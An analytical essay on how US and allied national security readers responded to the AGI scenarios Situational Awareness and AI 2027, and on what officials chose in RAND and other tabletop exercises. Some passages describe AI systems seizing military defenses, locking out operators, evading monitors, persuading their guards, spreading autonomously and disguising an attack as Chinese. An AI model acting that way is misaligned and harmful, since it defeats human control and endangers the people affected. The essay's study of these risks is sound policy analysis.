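Few people in or near national security have published their views on *Situational Awareness* or *AI 2027*. The two clearest cases are Vice President JD Vance, who says he read a paper that was almost certainly *AI 2027*, and the military theorist Ben Zweibelson, who relied heavily on *Situational Awareness* in an article about the future of war. Both discussed the possibility of losing control of AI, and both repeatedly returned to what China would do.

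People who publish their reactions are not typical readers. Someone who found *AI 2027* silly is unlikely to write about it, and an official who works on classified plans may not be free to. Published reactions therefore probably exaggerate how seriously the defense world takes AGI. It is less clear that they exaggerate support for racing, because readers frightened by the technology also had a reason to write.

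### Ivanka Trump and JD Vance

In 2024 Ivanka Trump, Donald Trump's daughter, shared *Situational Awareness* on social media and praised it, according to Fortune (2025). She held no public office, but her post shows that the essay reached the next president's family within months. It doesn't show what she took from the essay. She may have admired its forecast of AGI by 2027 without having an opinion about its plans for beating China.

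In *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, a podcast episode released on May 21, 2025, Vance discussed AI with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat and told him, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." The newsletter writer thezvi quotes the remark in *AI #117*. Vance didn't name the paper, but the guest was presumably Daniel Kokotajlo, whose conversation with Douthat, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, had come out six days earlier.

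Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He called the competition partly an arms race and worried that China might not pause too, in which case "we find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

Vance pictured AI as something the Chinese government would use to control Americans. This is nearly the reverse of *AI 2027*, where the United States refuses China's offer of a pause and China's own AI betrays Beijing. He may have rejected the story's speculative account of China, or answered from views he already held.

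Still, Vance didn't rule out a pause. In the newsletter, thezvi treated his answer as an opening offer to pause if it was necessary and China did the same, and thought it much better than expected. That interpretation is generous, since Vance had said "I don't know". But American officials had talked for years about beating China in technology, which usually leaves no room for a pause, so his indecision is some evidence that the warning affected his thinking. The evidence would be stronger if he had brought up the subject himself.

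Vance also didn't adopt the timetable in *AI 2027*. He expected fairly slow economic change and compared AI to the cash machine, which he said had left the country with more bank tellers than before. He thought truck drivers might get more sleep and better wages. He worried more about teenagers growing attached to chatbots, and then about the collapse of cybersecurity and AI-driven interference with communications in space. He proposed no policy on pausing, but he hoped the Pope would provide moral leadership on AI, which he thought the American government was not equipped to do on its own.

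In a radio interview with Glenn Beck, Vance said the United States was ahead of China in AI but that people shouldn't believe anyone who called it "way ahead." The Blaze reported that he didn't want Americans to arrive on a future battlefield with muskets and find the Chinese carrying M-16s. Like Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison, this one leaves out the possibility that AI could turn on the side using it. Later, in September 2026, Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) reported his discomfort with some uses of AI and with treating it as a person. These concerns are closer to what he told Douthat about chatbots than to a fear of misaligned superintelligence.

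### A military reading of Situational Awareness

Marine Corps University Press published Zweibelson's article *Strong Artificial Intelligence* in February 2026, though he was giving his own views and not those of the Marine Corps. He wants "the Free World to both win the AGI race and avert existential risks".

He takes much of his view of AGI from Aschenbrenner. He compares the step from today's AI to AGI with the step from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb, thinks superintelligence might follow AGI in less than a year, and calls 2027 to 2030 the crucial window. He also accepts Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead of a year or two would leave time for caution, and he worries that stolen secrets could keep China only three to six months behind.

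Zweibelson goes further than Aschenbrenner on the danger of preventive war. He thinks AGI may be the only emerging threat that some governments would consider grave enough to justify a nuclear first strike.

Zweibelson also draws on writers who are more afraid of AI itself, including Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book that any superintelligence built with something like current methods would kill everyone. Zweibelson writes that AGI, unlike a nuclear weapon, could turn on its operators without their noticing. He calls his approach "techno-eschatology", after the game theorist Anatol Rapoport's term for theories of war in which history is heading towards one final battle. In this view, the contest over AGI might be the last war, because it either settles every conflict or leaves nobody able to fight.

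Two short stories frame the article. In the first, an American AGI insists that only it can stop China's AGI, and in May 2030 it takes control of the country's defenses. China's AGI responds within 12 hours, and the two systems destroy nearly all advanced technology, returning people to seventeenth-century conditions. In the second story, China uses AGI against Taiwan, and 80% of Taiwan's population suddenly loses the will to resist. The United States and its NATO allies later switch on an AGI defense network, and the leaders of 27 nations promise that humans will make the major decisions, but a week later the network's operators are locked out.

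The United States doesn't win in either story, yet most of Zweibelson's concrete recommendations are about winning. He wants democracies to restrict access to sensitive AI technology immediately, use sanctions and export controls to hold back China and Russia, and keep critical AI infrastructure on American territory. He also wants much better security at the labs.

Zweibelson warns that fear of losing the race to China could make democracies reckless, and he asks whether AGI needs something like the nuclear nonproliferation regime, set up before anyone builds the "bomb". But he doubts that authoritarian governments would accept real limits, so he falls back on two of Aschenbrenner's ideas, a longer lead and the use of weaker, trusted AI systems to watch stronger ones. His own article casts doubt on both. He writes that human monitors would be unable to detect an AGI turning against them,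 and that it might persuade those guarding it to help. If he is right, it is hard to see how a country would use the extra time that a longer lead provides.

### Similar conclusions without the scenarios

People in national security can reach much the same conclusions without reading either work. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) cites neither. The three wrote it at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, after dozens of discussions with national security leaders.

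Generous and colleagues argue that defense planning depends on both the pace of building weapons and the pace of scientific progress, and that AI is putting the two out of step. The US Navy began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031, and plans to use the class until late in the century. Meanwhile, some sciences have sped up enormously. The researchers calculate that, at the rate of progress between 1994 and 2016, predictions of protein structure would not have matched the accuracy of the AI system AlphaFold until the 2070s.

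AI also makes it cheap to try ideas that will probably fail. Half a dozen mathematicians might need a year and about a million dollars to come up with one promising approach to breaking a code. AI agents can generate and test a thousand new algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars, so they are worth running even if each attempt has only a tiny fraction of a good human team's chance of success.

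Generous and colleagues therefore claim, much as Aschenbrenner does, that being several months ahead in AI could give a country a massive strategic advantage. They add that such a gap could provoke attacks on AI infrastructure, and suggest norms or treaties to limit them. Their main proposal is an "AI Factory for Defense Science", where the national laboratories would run large numbers of AI agents to find out what weapons and weaknesses an adversary might discover. They concede that, to their knowledge, AI had not yet produced a breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. The factory would also bring a lot of computing power to laboratories like their own, so they have a stake in whether readers accept their argument.

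Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, also came to expect very capable AI, but for different reasons. In the podcast episode *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, he said it would quite likely arrive during Donald Trump's presidency, citing clear trend lines he had seen while working in government.

The language of racing also predates the scenarios. The Eisenhower School, part of the Pentagon's National Defense University, trains senior officers and officials in the industrial side of national security. It posted *Keep Moving Forward* (2024), a study subtitled "The Race to Secure Competitive Advantage in Artificial Intelligence", four days before Aschenbrenner released *Situational Awareness*. The class that wrote it had held 45 meetings with government, industry and academia in the United States and Taiwan, and adopted the motto that the AI race "will be won by whoever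 uses it most and best".

A later study in the Eisenhower School's *Industry Studies Group Papers* describes China as investing aggressively in AI and quantum computing to outpace the United States. It calls for institutional reform, surges of innovation and stronger international partnerships. A country that falls behind in this kind of race can still catch up by using AI better, so it doesn't have to sacrifice everything else to reach AGI first. But an officer who had spent a year studying the "AI race" would find Aschenbrenner's version familiar.

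### Readers who were not persuaded

In his Lawfare review, Kannegieter drew nearly the opposite lesson from *Situational Awareness*. He warned that selling false existential stakes to national security officials is dangerous, because people who think the next few years will decide everything can justify almost anything. His precedent was the domino theory, the Cold War belief that one country's fall to communism would bring down its neighbors. He blamed it for American support of coups in Latin America and for the Vietnam War. With another ten years, he argued, governments could make progress on alignment and build some trust with each other, and would not need desperate measures such as nationalizing the labs.

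In August 2024 Kannegieter wrote that large language models couldn't reason, citing GPT-4's failure to solve even 10% of arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. Later systems overcame most of the weaknesses he listed. That weakens his argument, which relied on AGI being further away than Aschenbrenner thought. But AGI could still arrive soon without giving anybody a decisive strategic advantage, and the stakes would then be smaller than Aschenbrenner claimed. Kannegieter also noted that Aschenbrenner was raising money for an investment fund based on his forecast. By October 2025 that fund managed more than $1.5 billion, according to Fortune.

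Other defense analysts reject the idea of a race to AGI but do not review either scenario. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defense think tank, welcomed the absence of AGI from the White House's AI Action Plan. Its *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025) argues that the term has no clear definition and is irrelevant to the main questions about how the country should develop and use AI. Paul Scharre, also of CNAS, told the podcaster Luisa Rodriguez that the United States and China were in an "adoption competition". He doubted that the two were in an arms race in spending, since AI accounted for only about 1% of the US defense budget.

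Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, takes the premise seriously but treats it as one possibility among several. On PBS he described a "scenario one" in which superintelligence is close, the first country to build it gains an enduring advantage, and the United States and China are both racing toward it. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, he reasons mainly from the future he considers most likely. He prefers managed competition with China to a Cold War-style arms race or a grand bargain. This approach makes sense for someone unsure which future is coming, but it could leave the United States poorly prepared for scenario one.

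Some researchers have instead asked how the contest might affect stability between great powers. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers commissioned with Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania. Among other questions, the contributors consider whether the risks are greatest before AGI exists, when nobody is sure how close anyone is to building it.

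### Why the race reading comes easily

American defense planners already saw China as a rival when they came to these scenarios. A speaker in a Carnegie Endowment discussion traced this to Trump's first term, when the government came to see China as the only country able to displace the United States as the world's most influential. The Biden administration largely kept that view. Joshua Steinman, who worked on cybersecurity at the White House in Trump's first term, calls the rivalry "the physics of the environment". The host of The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Under Trump?* quotes the phrase and rejects it, arguing that neither conflict nor an arms race is inevitable.

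Someone who plans against a particular rival may also read that rival's intentions into ambiguous evidence. An article in the journal of the Alexander Hamilton Society, an American foreign policy group, calls China the United States' "primary strategic adversary" and says China has pursued AGI through coordinated state policy since 2017. Its evidence includes the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and city governments' five-year plans. Such evidence is also consistent with ordinary industrial policy, as in the argument over the commission's Manhattan Project proposal.

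Defense planners have to consider worst cases. Generous and colleagues write that the absence of public reports of dangerous breakthroughs "should not provide comfort", since a country that made one would keep it secret. They think it reasonable to guess that adversaries are using AI agents, or soon will be, to generate and evaluate tens of thousands of breakthroughs in military technology every week. That is a lot to infer from a lack of public reports, but a planner who wrongly assumed the opposite might lose a war.

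The worst cases in both *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* include China winning and the AI escaping control. Defense planners know how to prepare for the first. Generous and colleagues point out that traditional defense planning deals with states and other groups of people and does not account for a powerful AI acting on its own.

Defense institutions also have more to do if the problem is China than if it is superintelligence itself. An official who decides that the United States must stay ahead can ask for computing power, better security and tighter export controls, while one who decides that nobody should build superintelligence has to win over the AI companies and a foreign government, and may have no budget for either. Militaries can also easily think of AI as equipment, though a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense might not be a tool that anyone controls. The US Department of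 War now has a Super Intelligence Office, which describes its job as putting "SI tools in the hands of warfighters at speed and scale", according to Soldier Systems.

Distrust of China makes the alternatives to racing look naive. Vance wondered whether China would pause, and Zweibelson doubts that authoritarian governments would accept real restrictions. A reader who is certain that China would cheat has in effect decided to race before reading either scenario. *AI 2027* can do little to change that reader's mind, because its account of China offering a pause is fiction.

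None of these readers attributed their conclusions to professional habit, so this explanation is an inference. The response to *Situational Awareness* also fits a simpler explanation, that Aschenbrenner told people to race and some of them agreed. Which parts of the essay people pass on may also matter. A course at Denmark's Aalborg University assigns passages on decisive military advantage, China's ability to compete, the dangers of authoritarian rule and the need for a healthy lead. The key sections on its reading list all come from the chapter about China rather than the one about alignment. The Free Press introduced Aschenbrenner as someone warning of the most important national security challenge since the atomic bomb.

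Worst-case planning can also lead officials to take loss of control seriously. Generous and colleagues describe a rogue AI as a possible state-level threat that might not respond to sanctions or even military force. They want the government to study such systems on a computer cut off from outside networks. They also want more secrecy about how defenders detect malicious AI, because future models may learn those methods from their training data. They recommend preparing teams and resources in case a system escapes. A government could do all of this without slowing its own AGI program.

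## What do officials choose when they play such scenarios through?

Tabletop exercises, in which participants play decision-makers facing an invented crisis, can include officials who have kept their views private, while published reactions come only from people who wanted to talk about AI in public. When RAND told participants in one exercise that China had decided to race to AGI, some wanted to race harder and others wanted an understanding with China. In another exercise, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had attacked the United States, and every group wanted China's help.

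### How RAND runs its exercises

RAND's Day After AGI exercises use a method that predates the current debate about AGI. According to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, researchers had used it to study nuclear proliferation before RAND applied it to information warfare in six exercises in the first half of 1995. Those exercises involved an imaginary war with Iran over a threat to Saudi Arabia.

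Several RAND reports on these exercises share the title *Infinite Potential*. The one by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describes the current format. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours. Most groups play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who advise the President on security, while a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Participants don't have to prepare. They speak for a department but don't have to imitate anyone who has run it.

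An expert briefs the group on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's. The participants discuss options that their fictional staffs have drafted and decide what to recommend to the President. By the second turn, the crisis has usually worsened, and they decide again. The facilitator then asks what they think of their earlier choices. Some groups also discuss what the government could have done to prevent the crisis.

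Smith and colleagues doubt that the US government can deal with AGI mainly by making policy in advance, because AGI's effects are so uncertain. They expect policy to develop through crises, so they want to know what information, abilities and plans officials would wish they had. Girven, describing the exercises for RAND, says their aim is preparedness, not prediction. At the time of Girven's account, RAND had run 52 exercises using nine plots, with about 13 people per exercise and more than 1,400 player hours in total. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations.

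The reports focus more on participants' reasons than on their votes. War on the Rocks argues that much of a game's value lies in those reasons, especially if people play it only once or twice. The exercises are therefore better evidence of which beliefs lead officials to favor racing than of how many officials favor it.

### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six runs of Two Moonshots, an exercise about a race between the United States and China. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided on a $200 billion program to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company says it has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

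The fictional program would cost about twice Luong's higher estimate of China's actual AI investment in 2025, but less than what four American companies invested that year.

The plot also includes evidence, missing from the US-China commission's public report, that China's leaders have chosen to race, so participants did not have to decide whether this was true. They did have to judge whether China could succeed in 12 months and whether the American company, which had an obvious reason to exaggerate, really had AGI.

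Many of the participants' proposals would have sped up American AI development. They often recommended investing capital in AI and relaxing energy regulations, and they discussed giving AI companies access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. They also debated exactly how China reaching AGI first would endanger the United States. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether being first would bring a lasting advantage.

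Participants' answers to that question affected how much risk they would accept. Those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Predd and colleagues found that this belief also influenced how seriously participants considered measures that would help American AI but might destabilize relations with China.

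Participants also disagreed about safety. Those who worried less about threats to humanity than about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or hold back Chinese AI. Those who emphasized the safety risks were willing to give up some of America's advantage in return for an understanding with China.

In the simplest version of RAND's mathematical model, a country that knows its rival is racing should race too. Yet some participants wanted an understanding with China just after learning that it had decided to race. They may have thought that a deal could still stop a program planned to last a year, a possibility the model excludes because each country chooses only once. Or they may have thought that losing control of AGI would be so bad that it mattered little which country lost control.

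Participants also disagreed about how much time they had, partly because they defined AGI differently. If the company's system can do most office work but cannot improve itself, the government might have months to check the claim and consult Congress. But if the system is about to start an intelligence explosion, a few weeks of deliberation could use up most of the available time. So an official who equates AGI with superintelligence has a reason to act before anyone can test the claim.

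The exercise does not show that believing in a first-mover advantage causes people to favor racing. Someone who already wants to beat China may find the advantage easier to believe in, and someone who already favors diplomacy may find the safety risks more convincing. To separate these possibilities, RAND would have to vary what it told participants about the advantage and see whether their recommendations changed.

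### Robot Insurgency

Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times over two months beginning in spring 2025, is about loss of control. In the first turn, a cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible.

In the second turn, a week later, the participants learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They have not communicated with anyone, and their motives are unknown.

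In all four runs, participants spent part of the first turn discussing who was behind the attack, and specifically whether it was China. They said a Chinese attack would be an act of war, requiring a forceful response to preempt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, participants would want a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they would need to cooperate with China quickly to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading.

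A government could not easily do all of this at once. If it began mobilizing against China in the Taiwan Strait, it would have trouble getting China to share information about infected networks a few days later. Participants therefore wanted a way to trace AI-enabled attacks quickly. They also looked for steps that would make sense no matter who was responsible, such as protecting military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots.

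The first turn is the more worrying part of the exercise, because a government might have to act before it knew the cause. Participants said uncertainty about further attacks would push them toward more aggressive responses and disruptive preventive measures. An AI could exploit this and avoid attention by making its attack look Chinese. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-5 does something similar when it warns the American military about terrifying new Chinese weapons.

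Once participants knew that the AI was acting on its own, all four groups said international cooperation, including with China, would be vital. They wanted a back channel to China, set up in advance so that officials on both sides would already be familiar with the danger. But they still saw China as a rival, and they wanted ways to deter it and other states from taking advantage of the crisis.

They were much less sure how to defeat the AI. Every group wanted to counterattack, and suggestions ranged from isolating an infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. One group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telecommunications they would need to coordinate a response. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far.

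None of the capabilities or plans that Smith and colleagues list would limit the development of more powerful AI. The closest are shutdown switches for robots and other machines, which would help after something had gone wrong. In every run, some participants wanted plans to keep AI research going during a cyberattack, because they thought only AI could defend against AI. The exercise started after the AI had escaped, which encouraged participants to focus on responding. Even so, it suggests that officials can take loss of control seriously and still conclude that they need better AI sooner.

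### Who was in the room

Smith and colleagues break down the participants in Robot Insurgency by run. Their "principals" are people who have held very senior government jobs.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
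| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former officials, and 11 of those were in the fourth run. The third run's 12 participants were mostly junior analysts and included only one official, so its results are weak evidence of what senior officials would do.

The fourth run is more informative because all its participants were current or former officials. Smith and colleagues report that a desire to cooperate with China against a rogue AI came up in all four runs, so it came up among officials and not only among analysts.

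The officials were not typical of the government, however. RAND looked first for people whose offices dealt with AI, then for people at agencies whose national security work AGI might affect. It also invited people recommended by other invitees and by its own AI experts. The officials came from the departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies, and the former officials included deputy secretaries. Officials who considered AGI unrealistic might have declined to take part in a two-hour exercise about it.

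The RAND center that runs the exercises received gifts from donors including Open Philanthropy and the investor Jaan Tallinn, who have also funded research on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND says its donors have no influence over its findings. Even without donor influence, the people who write an exercise decide whether the threat in it comes from a foreign government or an AI.

### Is a rogue AI too easy a test?

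Participants in Robot Insurgency who wanted China's help had nothing to lose by asking for it, since the AI was already attacking both countries and neither could use it against the other. Their alternative was to fight the AI alone. Their choice therefore does not show that officials would stop racing if they understood the danger of losing control.

The committee in *AI 2027* has a much harder choice than officials do in Robot Insurgency, because the evidence against Agent-4 is ambiguous and stopping might let China win. Officials who cooperate readily in Robot Insurgency could still vote to keep using Agent-4.

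In Two Moonshots, which comes closer to this choice, participants had to weigh safety against the possible benefits of being first, and the agreement disappeared. But its plot did not include evidence that a particular AI was deceiving its developers. An exercise could combine that tradeoff with signs of deception by giving participants an American AGI that is ahead of China's and shows suspicious behavior, then asking whether to shut it down. Their answer would show how they act on a warning when they could still benefit from racing.

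### The view from Ottawa

The Canadian government has also helped organize a discussion of such futures. On March 26, 2025, the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, describe the five futures they considered, all set around 2030:

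- **AI stall.** AI is about as capable as it is today but easier to control.
- **Precarious precipice.** AI is advanced but still short of AGI. Users can mostly control it, but society has become vulnerable because it depends on it.
- **Hypercompetition.** Two or more actors have superintelligence they can control, which could lead to an extremely fast and destructive war.
- **Hyperpower.** One actor has a superintelligence it can control.
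- **Rogue ASI.** At least one superintelligence is beyond human control.

The hyperpower future is close to what Aschenbrenner hopes the United States will achieve, but Cass-Beggs and da Mota list it under the risk of "global tyranny". A country like Canada has little chance of building the first superintelligence, so a decisive advantage would almost certainly belong to someone else. Canadians could reasonably prefer an American hyperpower to a Chinese one without wanting either.

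The list also separates a superintelligence that people can control from one they can't, and gives a policy response for each. This makes it harder for readers to unknowingly assume that the winner could control its superintelligence.

The workshop's recommendations went well beyond those from Robot Insurgency. They included arms control agreements between the leading AI powers and safeguards against any one company, politician or country taking control of advanced AI. The strongest was to prevent anyone in the world from building AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process had found the risk tolerable. Participants raised the idea of agreed protocols for sabotage and retaliation, citing Hendrycks's proposal for deterrence. They also wanted governments to promote the adoption of reliable AI.

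It is hard to know how far Canadian security officials held these views. The workshop followed the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what was said but not reveal who said it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota took their description of the futures from a background paper that participants received beforehand, and they say the final text does not necessarily reflect everyone's views. They wrote it for an initiative that exists to promote international governance of AI. A workshop run by a defense contractor might have produced different recommendations from the same five futures.

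The workshop took place shortly before *AI 2027* came out, so the scenario could not have inspired it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota later cited *AI 2027* as an example of a scenario study, but their recommendations support international limits rather than a race.

### When the plot is about something else

Most AI crises that officials might face are unrelated to the first superintelligence, and several exercises cover these more ordinary dangers. These exercises show what officials discuss when nobody has told them there is a race.

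*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Each had 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members, a stronger group for this purpose than most of those in Robot Insurgency. In the scenario, criminals use an AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model with few safeguards and publishes its weights, so others can run it themselves.

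The officials found it awkward to act against a company they had promoted. They would have to admit a failure of governance and accept the economic and political consequences of damaging a strategic asset. They also had no reliable way to test the model themselves, so they depended on risk assessments from the developer, which had an interest in playing down the danger.

Both problems would be worse in a national AGI project. A government that had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the project, and had told the public that second place was unacceptable, would find it very hard to accept evidence that its AI was misaligned. It would have the authority to pause, but its large stake in continuing is a reason to doubt Aschenbrenner's hope that it would be willing to give up part of its lead to work on safety.

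The European officials disagreed about whether to share information on threats only with trusted allies or more widely, including with potential adversaries. They wanted international arrangements that could start working quickly, because negotiations during the crisis were too slow. American participants in Robot Insurgency also complained that negotiations were too slow.

*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) summarizes ten runs of a larger RAND exercise on biological weapons, with 119 senior officials, analysts and other experts. In the scenario, the accidental release of an AI-designed virus causes a pandemic, and several states and other groups then race to acquire similar weapons. Participants debated whether AI had transformed the biological threat or only added to it, and whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Their highest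 priority was better disease surveillance and early warning.

This scenario includes a race for a weapon, but several countries could have it at once, so none needs to be first to avoid permanent defeat. The participants' main request would protect the United States without requiring it to build the best weapon. There may be no such option against a rival's superintelligence. If Aschenbrenner is right about how powerful superintelligence would be, a country that relied on defenses alone would fall behind.

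*Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) covers 26 more games, in which advanced AI causes severe economic disruption. As in the earlier games, participants had a reason to fear AI besides China, here a collapse of economic stability and public trust.

On July 21, 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a different kind of exercise for members of the House committees on homeland security and on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. A bipartisan group played the US government. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese government.

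The plot involved a crisis over Taiwan in 2027. Defense One (2026) reports that participants had to decide which networks to defend first and whether moving American forces would deter China or make the crisis worse. China's attacks included AI-related interference with logistics and a misinformation campaign that used AI. Reporters then had to leave so that the lawmakers could speak freely, and their decisions are not public.

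The lawmakers in this exercise vote on defense spending and AI policy, unlike most of RAND's participants. Because the AI they faced was a Chinese weapon that did what China wanted, they could learn a lot about defending American networks but nothing about whether the United States could control its own AI. If Congress mostly encounters AI in exercises like this one, its members will have more practice thinking of AI as part of the contest with China than as a separate danger.

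### Comparing the exercises

| Exercise | Size | Main danger in the plot | Prominent recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | Six runs | China races to AGI | Divided between racing harder and an understanding with China |
| Robot Insurgency | Four runs, 50 people | Uncontrolled AI attacks | Cooperation with China once the cause is known |
| RAND's biological exercise | Ten runs, 119 people | An AI-designed virus spreads | Disease surveillance and early warning |
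| The three European exercises | 45 to 60 people | Criminals misuse a national AI champion | Independent testing and agreed crisis thresholds |
| Ottawa workshop | One day, about 30 people | Five different futures | International cooperation and limits on AGI |

Participants' recommendations depended on the danger in the plot. This is weak evidence that scenarios influence policy, because participants in an exercise have to treat its plot as real. Someone can agree to cooperate with China in a game about rogue AI without believing that rogue AI is likely. Readers of a published scenario, by contrast, can reject its premises, as Vance seems to have done with the timetable of *AI 2027*.

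The differences between the exercises could also have causes other than the plots. RAND did not assign people to Two Moonshots or Robot Insurgency at random, so one may have attracted more people who were worried about China. It also made small changes to Robot Insurgency between runs. The Ottawa workshop lasted a full day, while the RAND exercises lasted two hours. Participants also influence one another, so a run with 11 people is closer to one observation than to 11.

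With so few groups, chance could explain a large difference in their choices. Suppose RAND had randomly assigned four groups to a plot about rogue AI and six to a plot about a Chinese race. If three of the four chose cooperation with China and only two of the six did, the difference would look large, but even if the plots had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 26% of the time. If all four chose cooperation and none of the six did, chance would be a poor explanation, because it would produce that split with a probability of only one in 210.

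All four groups in Robot Insurgency wanted to cooperate, but a sample that small leaves a lot of room for doubt. Even if the four had been a random sample of all such groups, the result would be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with as few as 47% of groups wanting to cooperate. They were not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is greater.

A better test would keep the plot the same and change one fact at a time. In Two Moonshots, for example, half the groups could learn that the American company's AI had lied to its developers. If those groups were much more willing to pause, the warning would explain the difference. RAND could then vary what participants learned about China's willingness to pause, which would show whether distrust of China cancels out the warning's effect.

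A survey experiment could test something similar on more people. Researchers would randomly assign participants to read one of four short texts, about a race with China, loss of control, both, or neither, and ask them all the same policy questions. The text covering both would matter most because *AI 2027* contains both themes. If people who read that text supported racing as much as those who read only about China, adding the warning about loss of control would have made no difference to support for racing.

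To have an 80% chance of detecting a modest rise in support for racing, from 50% to 60%, such a survey would need nearly 400 people for each text. Researchers could easily recruit that many members of the public, but not that many senior national security officials. With about 40 officials per text, they could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise from 50% to 80%.

War on the Rocks suggests games are arguably more realistic than surveys, because players' decisions have consequences within the game. Officials also hear objections from colleagues, as they would in a real meeting. A text that persuades an official reading it alone might have little effect once the treasury secretary asks what a pause would cost.

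## Would the first country to build AGI really win everything?

The first country to build AGI would gain a great deal, but it would dominate every rival only if five things were true:

1. Its lead lasts long enough to use.
2. It can quickly turn better AI into weapons or economic power.
3. It can prevent nuclear retaliation.
4. Its rivals do not stop it first.
5. Its leaders are willing to use their position.

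If each of these conditions had a 70% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance of all five holding would be about 17%. At 95% each, it would be about 77%. Nobody knows the real numbers, but people who expect an intelligence explosion that takes only weeks tend to favor estimates near the higher figure, because that speed would make several of the conditions easier to meet.

### How long would a lead last?

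A lead could become much more valuable if AI systems took over AI research. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) uses Eth and Davidson's estimate that recent software progress has had about the same effect as doubling computing power every six months. At that pace, a six-month lead is equivalent to having twice the computing power. Eth and Davidson think automated research could speed up progress three to six times, shortening the doubling time to one to two months. The same lead would then be equivalent to having 8 to 64 times the computing power. But the follower would reach the same point six months later unless something stopped it, so the leader would have to use its advantage within those six months.

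The follower could also steal the leader's work. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends that the US government prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first. If that is possible, China could presumably do the same to the United States.

According to Luong's figures, the United States has far more computing power than China. That advantage would matter more if AIs did the research, because computing power would determine how many of them could work at once.

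It is less clear whether the United States can keep its lead. The AI company Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, describes two scenarios for 2028 and argues that America's main task is to avoid squandering its advantage. In the bad scenario, China catches up with the help of American computing power. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* treats Washington's belief that it can "lock in" a lasting lead as hubris.

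China may not be trying to reach AGI first. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology and are not aiming for AGI. CNAS found that AGI was moving up Beijing's list of priorities but was not the guiding goal that it is in Silicon Valley. This makes an American lead more likely to last, but also means China may do well in the parts of the competition that don't depend on having the best model.

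### When a lead grows by itself

A country might also dominate through economic growth, without inventing any new weapon. Sytsma models two economies in which AGI can fully replace human labor, with one starting three months to two years ahead of the other. After that, the gap between them depends on how good each country's AI is and how widely the country uses it.

Let *Q* be the gap in quality and *U* the gap in use. With some changes of notation, and assuming that there is plenty of hardware, the model is:

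d*Q*/d*t* = *βU* − *sQ*

d*U*/d*t* = *ρQ* − *mU*

Here *β* is how much developers learn from wider use, and *ρ* is how much better AI leads to wider use. The follower closes the gap in quality at rate *s*, for instance by copying, and the gap in use at rate *m*. The lead keeps growing if

*βρ* > *sm*

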